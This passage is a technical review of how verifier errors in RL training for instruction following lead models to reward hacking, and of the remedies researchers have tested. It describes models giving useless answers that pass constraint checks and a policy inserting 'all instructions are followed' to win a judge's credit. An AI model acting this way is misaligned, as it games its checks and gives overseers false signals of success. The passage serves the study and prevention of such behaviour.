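This is convincing evidence that the weaker verifier caused the cheating, but less convincing evidence against inheritance. On a task that the model can't solve, the list may be the only answer that passes. Every accepted answer is then a list from the start, so even the ideal update would make lists go from very rare to very common. Of the 498 shortcuts that Helff and colleagues found in released models, 458 were in the harder half of the tasks, which fits this explanation. Longer training also seems to matter. Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more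 RLVR, took 13.

### The multiplication experiment

To find out whether training changes the mix for a single prompt, Li, Pandey and Chen built a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The model, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, multiplies two digits between 2 and 9. There are 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, the strings from "00" to "99". For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one wrong string.

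They varied how many prompts share the same wrong string. At one extreme, every prompt has its own. At the other, all 64 accept the same one. The verifier makes equally many errors in both cases. The hack fraction is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts, and the ideal update would leave it unchanged. These are averages over ten runs of 400 steps:

| | Hack fraction | True accuracy |
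|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.128 | 0.441 |
| After training, each prompt accepts its own wrong string | 0.025 | 0.974 |
| After training, all prompts accept the same wrong string | 0.160 | 0.840 |

Training nearly eliminated the errors that only one prompt accepted. The shared error remained, but the average of 0.160 is weak evidence that it grew. The ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median of 0.11 is below the starting value.

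The prompts affect each other because they share the model's parameters. When training makes "37" more likely as the answer to one prompt, it tends to make "37" more likely for others too. Let $V$ be the pass rate, which is also the average reward. Where the verifier accepts "37", the answer has an advantage of $1-V$ before any division by the standard deviation. Where the verifier rejects it, the advantage is $-V$. If a share $u$ of the prompts accepts it and all prompts have equal influence, the net push is

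$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

At a pass rate of 0.5, an error that the verifier accepts on 90% of prompts gets a push of +0.4, and one that it accepts on 10% gets −0.4. An error grows only while its acceptance rate exceeds the pass rate, so it can grow early in training and shrink later as the pass rate rises.

In practice, the prompts don't have equal influence. A prompt has more influence on another if the model often gives the wrong answer there and if changing that answer's probability strongly affects the other prompt. This calculation also leaves out other effects of sharing parameters that are about as large. A version with measured weights predicted the direction of the cross-prompt effect for 93% of the averages checked, but only 70% of individual prompts.

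Li, Pandey and Chen confirmed the role of sharing a transformer across prompts by giving each prompt its own copy. The number of prompts on which the verifier accepted the same error then made almost no difference. Accuracy reached 0.959 when the verifier accepted the error on all 64 prompts.

The learning rate decides whether an error ends up above or below its starting level. This table shows the change in the hack fraction with Adam, the optimiser used in the main experiment:

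| Learning rate | Each prompt has its own error | All prompts share one error | Verifier reward with the shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |

The shared error always does better than the separate ones, but a developer who watched only the reward couldn't tell the last three rows apart. The main results show a fairly mild case because they come from the smallest learning rate that nearly reached the maximum reward. With GRPO on sampled answers, the shared error grew by 0.663.

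The number of prompts that share an error also affects which repairs are worth making. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong strings per prompt, one shared by all prompts and one unique to each. One fix removed the shared string and the other removed all the unique ones, each eliminating 64 errors. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 0.987 after removing the shared string and 0.909 after removing the unique ones. At 0.003, the difference was 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case.

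A KL penalty brings the result closer to inheritance, which isn't always an improvement. With separate errors, a β of 0.3 kept the hack fraction at its starting value and reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty also prevented training from removing the errors.

### Is neglecting the request a shared error?

None of these experiments used instruction-following prompts, so applying their results here is an inference. Yoon and colleagues do group instruction following with other settings where models exploit flaws in verification.

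Few constraint checks depend on the request, so a short reply that meets the constraint but ignores the request passes on almost every prompt. Only the wording has to change with the constraint. If the multiplication result also applies here, this is the kind of error that training is most likely to preserve or amplify. The loss of quality on prompts that the model had already passed before training suggests the same.

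Some constraints, such as a minimum of 972 words, reject short replies, but they can encourage padding. If 80% of training prompts accept a short reply, the simple formula gives a push towards brevity of +0.35 at a pass rate of 45% and −0.10 at 90%. In Goldstein and colleagues' work, answers kept getting shorter after the reward plateaued, which suggests that few of their prompts rejected short answers.

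Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that Zhang's result differs from the studies of amplification because errors in code tests are specific to each task. They haven't tested this explanation on a real language model. It also doesn't fit the results perfectly, since Zhang's false positives stayed level, while the false positives accepted for only one prompt in the multiplication experiment nearly disappeared. The shared error in that experiment is always the same string, whereas a language model's shortcut is usually a way of answering.

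### When false positives speed up their own growth

The last experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) comes closer to testing a shared way of answering across prompts. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The text to copy varied, but copying the hint always produced a wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

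Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO with the same verifier, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. If training had preserved the initial even split between correct answers and copied hints, about half would have been correct.

Moya and colleagues also worked out when this happens. They assume exact gradients, a fixed verifier and no wrongly rejected answers. Let $p$ be the pass rate, $q$ the share of false positives among accepted answers, and $z$ the logarithm of the ratio of false positives to correct answers. For the correct answers $G$, the false positives $H$ and the rejected answers $N$, let $\bar s$ be the change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of that group fastest. Then

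$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The false positives' share grows when the bracket is positive. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones reinforces false positives more than correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ because more common false positives supply more of the training signal, which reinforces them further.

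A simple case shows how much depends on variety. Suppose there is one false positive and $K$ equally likely correct answers, each with its own adjustable parameter. The bracket then becomes

$$-\frac{1}{K} + q\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

which is positive when $q$ is greater than $1/(K+1)$. With a single correct answer, the false positive needs more than half of the accepted answers to gain ground. With 100 correct answers, it needs only about 1%, because training favours whichever individual answer is already more likely. A stock reply such as "0 1 2 3 4" competes with a great many different explanations, so in this model it would win from a very small share. Real explanations share most of their parameters and support each other, so the true threshold should be higher.

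Moya and colleagues also found, in a small simulation, that the starting share of false positives among accepted answers mattered. When it was 10%, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. A developer who stopped checking correctness after the first few rounds could miss the decline in the 30% case.

No one can detect the problem from the reward or from anything else computed from the verifier's verdicts. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the training records are identical, and collecting more verdicts doesn't help.

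Outside information about correctness helps counter the verifier's errors. In one experiment, researchers audited accepted answers against the true solutions and added a correction that pushed the model away from the errors they found. After 20 rounds, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when only a quarter were. These audits were easy because the problems had exact solutions, whereas auditing an explanation of photosynthesis would require someone to judge its quality.

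### Rounds, steps and a verifier that changes

Most of this evidence comes from longer training and doesn't isolate the effect of repeated rounds:

| Study | Length of training | Verifier during training |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | About 260 steps | Random errors at a fixed rate |
| Rad and colleagues | Two passes through the prompts | Random errors at a fixed rate |
| Egashira and colleagues | One pass through the prompts | Fixed |
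| Zhang | 400 steps, with a continuation to 800 | Fixed |
| Helff and colleagues | About 500 steps | Fixed |
| Li, Pandey and Chen | 400 steps | Fixed |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | 150 steps | Fixed |
| Moya and colleagues | 20 rounds, measured after 0, 5, 10 and 20 | Fixed |
| Wolf and colleagues (below) | Four rounds, measured after each | Retrained every round |

None of these studies compares few rounds with many while keeping the total amount of training and the verifier fixed, even if each GRPO step counts as a small round. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, more rounds also mean more training, so the effect of repeating rounds can't be separated from the effect of training longer.

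*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies rounds in which the reward model changes along with the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and the policy then trains to score well on it. Eventually the policy produces answers that the reward model overrates. In the iterated version, people compare answers from the latest policy, and a new reward model learns from their choices.

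Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with a small policy of 410 million parameters, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters to provide the true score. In the first round, the policy's true score eventually became negative as it moved further from its starting point. By the fourth, the retrained reward models agreed much more closely with the large one, and the true score stayed positive even at that distance. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

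Keeping all the old comparisons worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data, but retraining also helped when the amount of data stayed constant. The new comparisons covered answers that the policy had recently learned to give, including those that exploited the previous reward model. Retraining on them corrected the reward model, whereas a digit counter is not retrained, so its errors remain in later rounds.

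The best results also came from restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned version in each round. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover, even with a new reward model. AutoIF lacks both safeguards, because its loop continues from the previous policy and keeps the same verification functions.

Retraining can also fail if the policy's own outputs mislead the new reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe a feedback loop in which the policy exploits a blind spot in the reward model, and feedback on the resulting poor answers reinforces that blind spot. They prevented this in tests that included Llama-3.2-1B by penalising the policy for steering later updates of the reward model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the large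 model labelled every new comparison by the same standard, whatever the policy had learned to exploit.

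## What keeps later rounds aimed at what the user wants?

Retraining the reward model helped Wolf and colleagues because a larger model supplied a reliable standard in every round. A program that counts words or digits provides no such standard for whether an answer fulfills the request. Developers have therefore tried to limit how much training changes the model, or to add a second signal that measures the quality of the answer.

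### Holding the model back

The simplest remedy is a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model that usually answers requests well. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the verifier reward alone with seven values of the penalty weight β between 0 and 0.05. At 0.05, the quality rating stayed at 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, or about two more of IFBench's 300 prompts. No value they tried maintained the original quality while keeping much of the gain produced by the usual value of 0.001.

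The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective doesn't predict this. With β at 0.05, it multiplies the odds of passing a single constraint by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and leaves the relative probabilities of the passing answers unchanged. Real updates can't make passing answers more likely without also changing the probabilities of many other answers, and those changes probably account for most of the KL divergence that the penalty allows.

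Guo and colleagues found that their models without an intent check kept taking shortcuts despite a KL penalty. When they added a KL penalty of 0.005 to their full recipe, the IFEval score fell by 1.11 points and the average on 12 general benchmarks fell by 1.30. There is a general reason to expect little from such penalties, because Moya and colleagues prove that no correction computed only from the policy and the verifier's verdicts can guarantee fewer false positives without sacrificing correct answers.

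Early stopping takes even fewer resources, since it needs only some extra evaluations. According to Guo and colleagues, the Tülu 3 developers stopped training when general capabilities started to decline. This works only if the harm starts later than the benefit, but in Goldstein and colleagues' run, the first 180 steps brought both the 16-point rise on IFBench and most of the collapse in answer length. The choice of benchmark also matters. The Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained lost far more on AlpacaEval than on MMLU, a knowledge test, so a developer who watched only MMLU would have stopped too late.

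### A bonus from a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues proposed adding a learned reward model that scores how well an answer responds to the prompt. If $V$ is the verifier's reward and $S$ the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold was set at 7 because that was close to the reward model's average score. It also limits how much the policy can gain from raising its reward model score, since a score of 12 earns no more than a score of 8.

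They trained with this reward for 1,100 steps:

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on constraints | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With the reward-model bonus | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The bonus prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but it also removed more than half of the gain on IFEval and about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. The two runs differed in other settings, including the number of answers per prompt, so the bonus may not account for all of these changes.

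The formula has a weakness on hard constraints. If a pass counts as 1, a useless answer that passes still earns 0.5, and a thoughtful answer that fails earns 0. These are the GRPO advantages in a group of eight where three answers pass and five fail:

| Answers that pass | Advantage of a good pass | Advantage of a useless pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good, one useless | +1.70 | −0.07 | −0.67 |
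| One good, two useless | +2.50 | +0.19 | −0.58 |
| Three useless | – | +1.29 | −0.77 |

In the last row, the advantages are the same as with the verifier alone, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the lower reward. The bonus therefore gives no protection when every passing answer is a shortcut, which is most likely with the hardest constraints.

### Requiring a judge's approval

The intent check in *IFDecorator* avoids this problem by making the second signal a condition. A judging model works out what the user wants from the instruction and decides whether the answer delivers it. Guo and colleagues combine its verdict with the other checks:

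$$R = V_{\text{intent}} \wedge V_{\text{scripts}} \wedge V_{\text{criteria}}$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the reward is 1 only if the answer passes every check. $V_{\text{scripts}}$ covers the constraints that programs check, and $V_{\text{criteria}}$ covers those, such as writing style, that the judging model also decides. In the group with three useless passes, every reward is now zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt, which wastes some computing time but does no harm.

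The check described earlier reduced shortcuts on the trap prompts. Dropping it raised the IFEval score but led to many more shortcuts. The full recipe also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's FollowBench score from 52.0 to 56.1, so the model also improved on constraints that need judgement.

The main drawback is having to run the judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, during training. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced shortcuts almost as much, but the trained model's average on general benchmarks fell from 66.95 to 64.70. With the larger judge, the average rose slightly to 67.18. A small judge can apparently detect a copied placeholder but still give poor guidance about what makes an answer good.

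Precise questions also helped. Guo and colleagues normally break the judged criteria into a checklist. When they replaced it with a single question, the IFEval score fell by 4.25 points and the general average by 3.15.

### Using the original model's likelihood

The reward behind the 40 wins in 45 comparisons mentioned earlier is CALIF ("Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following"), which Yoon and colleagues introduced in October 2026. It needs no judge because it uses the original model's probabilities as a rough sign of whether an answer fits the request.

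The measure is the average log-probability described earlier, which the reference model assigns to an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens given only the request $x$:

$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Rewarding this number directly, with a bonus proportional to $e^{\ell}$, produced the long, repetitive answers described earlier. Only 18% of their two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71% before training.

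CALIF instead defines a range of acceptable values for each prompt. Before training, the reference model writes one answer to the full prompt and another to the request alone. The likelihoods of these two answers, both measured given only the request, are the lower bound $\ell_0$ and the upper bound $\ell_1$. The reward is then

$$r_{\text{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r & \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + \alpha & \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

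where $r$ is the usual share of constraints met and α is 0.1. An answer inside the range with $r = 0$ gets nothing. If the lower bound happens to exceed the upper one, no answer gets the bonus, and anything above $\ell_1$ still earns zero.

Suppose the bounds for the photosynthesis prompt are −1.5 and −0.7. These three answers all contain exactly five numbers:

| Answer | Average log-probability | Reward |
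|---|---|---|
| "No. 0 1 2 3 4," | −6.0 | 1.0 |
| A full explanation | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| One sentence repeated many times | −0.3 | 0 |

The method probably works, even though the bare list gets nearly as much reward as the explanation, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. If all eight answers in a group pass and four of them get the bonus, the standard deviation is only 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Without the bonus, this group would provide no signal. A bonus of 0.001 would give almost the same advantages, which fits the finding that every α from 0.001 to 1.0 preserved quality.

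The experiments on Qwen3-1.7B show what each bound contributes:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

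If the lower bound is removed, curt replies get the bonus too, and the results resemble those of ordinary training. Answers grow longer and worse without the upper bound. Estimating each bound from eight sampled answers, and narrowing or widening the range to match, made little difference.

Averaged over the five model settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, while quality stayed about the same, at 4.59 compared with 4.51. On the musical prompt from the earlier section, the CALIF model wrote the required "!?!?" markers and defined each of the four forms.

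CALIF beat the original models in 40 comparisons and lost in five. Three of the losses were on ComplexBench's measure of usefulness and factual accuracy, where scores changed by an average of −0.1 points. CALIF prevented the 6.3-point drop that ordinary training caused there, but it didn't make the answers more useful. On AdvancedIF, the share of answers that met every criterion rose by an average of 3.5 points.

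### Likelihood or a judge?

Yoon and colleagues also gave the same 0.1 bonus based on a judge's rating. An answer earned it if it satisfied at least one constraint and scored above the judge's average. One judge was the original model, and the other was the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: satisfaction | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: satisfaction | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
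|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Original model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

CALIF led on constraint satisfaction, and the larger judge led on quality. The quality ratings favour the judges somewhat, because training and evaluation used the same rating instructions. CALIF was best on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B, including the three rubric benchmarks. The comparison covers only one way of using a judge, and making the judge's approval mandatory might have worked better.

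CALIF takes much less compute than a judge. It needs two reference answers per prompt before training (about 190,000 for this dataset), and then at most one extra pass through the reference model for each new answer.

Likelihood measures how typical an answer is for the original model, so a fluent explanation with a wrong fact can get the full bonus. Because the score is averaged over tokens, a model could also learn to pad a useless reply with predictable text until its average looked normal. Ten improbable tokens at −6 followed by 50 predictable ones at −0.2 average about −1.2, which is inside the example range. However, Yoon and colleagues did not see repetition increase in this way.

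The lower bound may also be too strict on hard constraints. The original model often ignores the constraint when answering the full prompt, so its answer reads naturally. If the user asked for every third word in French, an answer that complied would look improbable by comparison and miss the bonus. This could partly explain why satisfaction rises less than with the verifier alone.

### Checking more of the instruction

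All these methods add a signal to a verifier that covers only part of the prompt. Another approach is to let the verifier cover more of it. *VerIF* sends constraints on length, format and keywords to code, and everything else to QwQ-32B, a model that reasons before giving its verdict. The reward is the average of two verdicts, each 1 or 0:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Code}(y, C_{\text{hard}}) + \text{LLM}(y, C_{\text{soft}})\big)$$

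The training prompts come from existing question-and-answer pairs. A language model reads each answer and describes constraints the answer already meets, so the question and constraints together have at least one sensible solution. This should exclude most prompts that only a shortcut can satisfy, like the two-word news article.

The developers trained the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B with different parts of the verifier. CFBench tests many types of constraint, including ones that need judgement.

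| Verifier during training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Code and reasoning model | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Reasoning model for all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Reasoning model, soft constraints only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Code, hard constraints only | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Training with code alone raised the IFEval score but lowered the CFBench score below its starting point. About 78% of the constraints in the prompts were soft, so this reward didn't cover most of what the prompts asked for. With both parts of the reward, one model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, but that model had a lot of room to improve. The score of a second model, already trained to reason, fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

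The reasoning model, QwQ, took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs to score a batch of 512 answers, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. The developers then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 130,000 of QwQ's verdicts. The verifier scored a batch in 120 seconds on a single GPU, a twelfth of the GPU time, and a model trained with it reached 80.0 on IFEval and 70.0 on CFBench.

Even this verifier doesn't directly check whether the answer fulfils the request, but a rubric can. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name and RIFL, a training method that rewards answers according to a list of criteria for each prompt. In an example rubric for a guide to hiking trails, one criterion is that the response recommends five to eight hikes in the Ozarks. The next criteria cover the format of the headings and the order of the trails. The list thus includes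 both the request and the constraints, and an answer earns the reward only if it meets every criterion.

In RIFL, people wrote the training prompts, and a model trained on expert examples wrote the rubrics. Another model, trained on human verdicts, checked the answers. This training raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 (1 is perfect), matching OpenAI's o3-mini. RIFL raised Llama 4 Maverick's AdvancedIF score from 51.4 to 58.1 and its MultiChallenge score from 37.4 to 40.3, while its IFEval score stayed at about 90.

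He and colleagues also tried giving partial credit, which lowered the AdvancedIF score to 53.6. They report 55.7 for an equal mixture of partial credit and the strict reward, but the three category scores they list for it average only 52.8. The strict reward scored higher overall than either figure, though partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4 against 56.4).

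### Judges are targets too

A policy trained against a judging model can learn to fool it. In early experiments, He and colleagues saw their model add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which earned credit from the judge. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as self-praise and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They say this solved the problem, but they give only examples, not rates, and rubrics can only cover tricks that someone has already noticed.

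*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, several of which describe much worse failures. One judge rewarded stock openings so reliably that 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Using several judges helps less than one might expect because their mistakes overlap. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

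Most of these failures involve a judge as the only check. If the answer must also pass a program, as in the intent check, an empty reply fails any constraint that requires some text. But an empty reply satisfies "no commas", so the protection depends on the constraint.

### What each remedy gains and costs

The scores in this table come from different models, tests and amounts of training, so you can't use them to rank the remedies. Each arrow goes from the score before training to the score after it.

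| Remedy | Constraint satisfaction | Evidence on quality | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, five settings | IFBench 27.0 → 44.9 | Rating 4.5 → 3.0 | – |
| KL penalty of 0.05, Qwen3-1.7B | IFBench 22.2 → 23.0 | Rating 4.0 → 4.0 | Almost none |
| Reward-model bonus, Tülu 3 8B | IFBench 25.5 → 30 | AlpacaEval 33.5 → 31.6 | An 8B reward model |
| Intent check, Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval 72.6 → 83.7 | Shortcuts 14.5% → 7.6% | A 32B judge |
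| CALIF, five settings | IFBench 27.0 → 34.6 | Rating 4.5 → 4.6 | One extra pass per answer |
| Code and reasoning model, Tülu 3 8B | IFEval 68.4 → 84.5 | AlpacaEval 7.9 → 22.0 | 80% of each step, or a trained 7B verifier |
| Rubrics, Llama 4 Maverick | IFEval 89.9 → 90.0 | AdvancedIF 51.4 → 58.1 | Expert labels and a large trained judge |

All three remedies tested on IFBench lost most of the gain that verifier-only training achieves there. Part of that gain came from answers that were useless to the user, so losing it isn't entirely a drawback. The larger gains with the intent check and the wider verifier are on IFEval, whose constraints are easier and closer to the training data.

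### Corrections between rounds

A developer can also look for false positives during training and correct for those it finds. Moya and colleagues do this with the projected audit correction, which adds to each update a push away from the false positives that auditors have found.

The push needs some care, because correct answers and false positives have much in common. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct answer and $p_H$ that of a false positive. The pass rate is their sum, and $g$ is its gradient, the direction in which the pass rate rises fastest. If $p_A$ is the probability of the false positives that auditors have found, the correction is

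$$u = -\lambda\left(I - \frac{g g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_A$$

The bracket removes the part of the push that would change the pass rate, $p_G + p_H$, so any fall in false positives must come with an equal rise in correct answers.

In a model with two parameters, suppose the gradient of $p_G$ is (1, 1), that of $p_H$ is (1, −0.5), and auditors have found every false positive. With λ at 1, the correction alone changes the probabilities at these rates:

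| | Correct answers | False positives | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push without the projection | −0.50 | −1.25 | −1.75 |
| Push with the projection | +0.53 | −0.53 | 0 |

The verifier still rewards the false positives, which adds 1.75 to their rate of change, so they decline only if the correction is stronger, with λ above about 3.3.

This correction produced the large gains on the digit-replacement task described earlier. Audits of open-ended answers would have to catch enough different shortcuts, because training the model away from one, such as "0 1 2 3 4", might do little to stop another, such as "config".

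Another option is to repair the verifier itself. In the multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues found that removing an error shared by all prompts could gain up to 38 points more than removing the same number of scattered errors. About 6 of those points probably reflect how common each error was at the start, since the gap was that large even when prompts shared no parameters. At the lower learning rate, where the gap was much smaller, sharing parameters may have contributed nothing. Li and colleagues made each repair before a training run, so the experiment doesn't show how well a repair works after the model has learned the shortcut.

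Constraint checks don't test whether a response addresses the user's request, which is the obvious shared error to fix. Adding an intent check is probably a better fix than setting a minimum length, which would also reject good short answers.

Auditing the verifier once before training isn't enough. Egashira and colleagues warn against judging a verifier only by simple error rates at the start, because the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Later audits can be small, because if 5% of accepted answers are false positives, a random sample of 60 accepted answers has about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

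Evidence from repeated rounds is scarce. Moya and colleagues measured their correction at several points over 20 rounds of GRPO, using a small model and an artificial task. Guo and colleagues tracked the shortcut rate through a single training run. The published quality results for the KL sweep, the reward-model bonus, CALIF, the wider verifier and the rubrics come from the end of single runs, though each run contains many small GRPO rounds. None of these experiments resets the reference model between rounds.

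If a developer recalculated CALIF's bounds after a round that had made answers slightly too brief, brief answers would be more likely under the new reference model and could start to earn the bonus. Using the original model for the bounds would avoid this, even if the KL penalty used a newer one.
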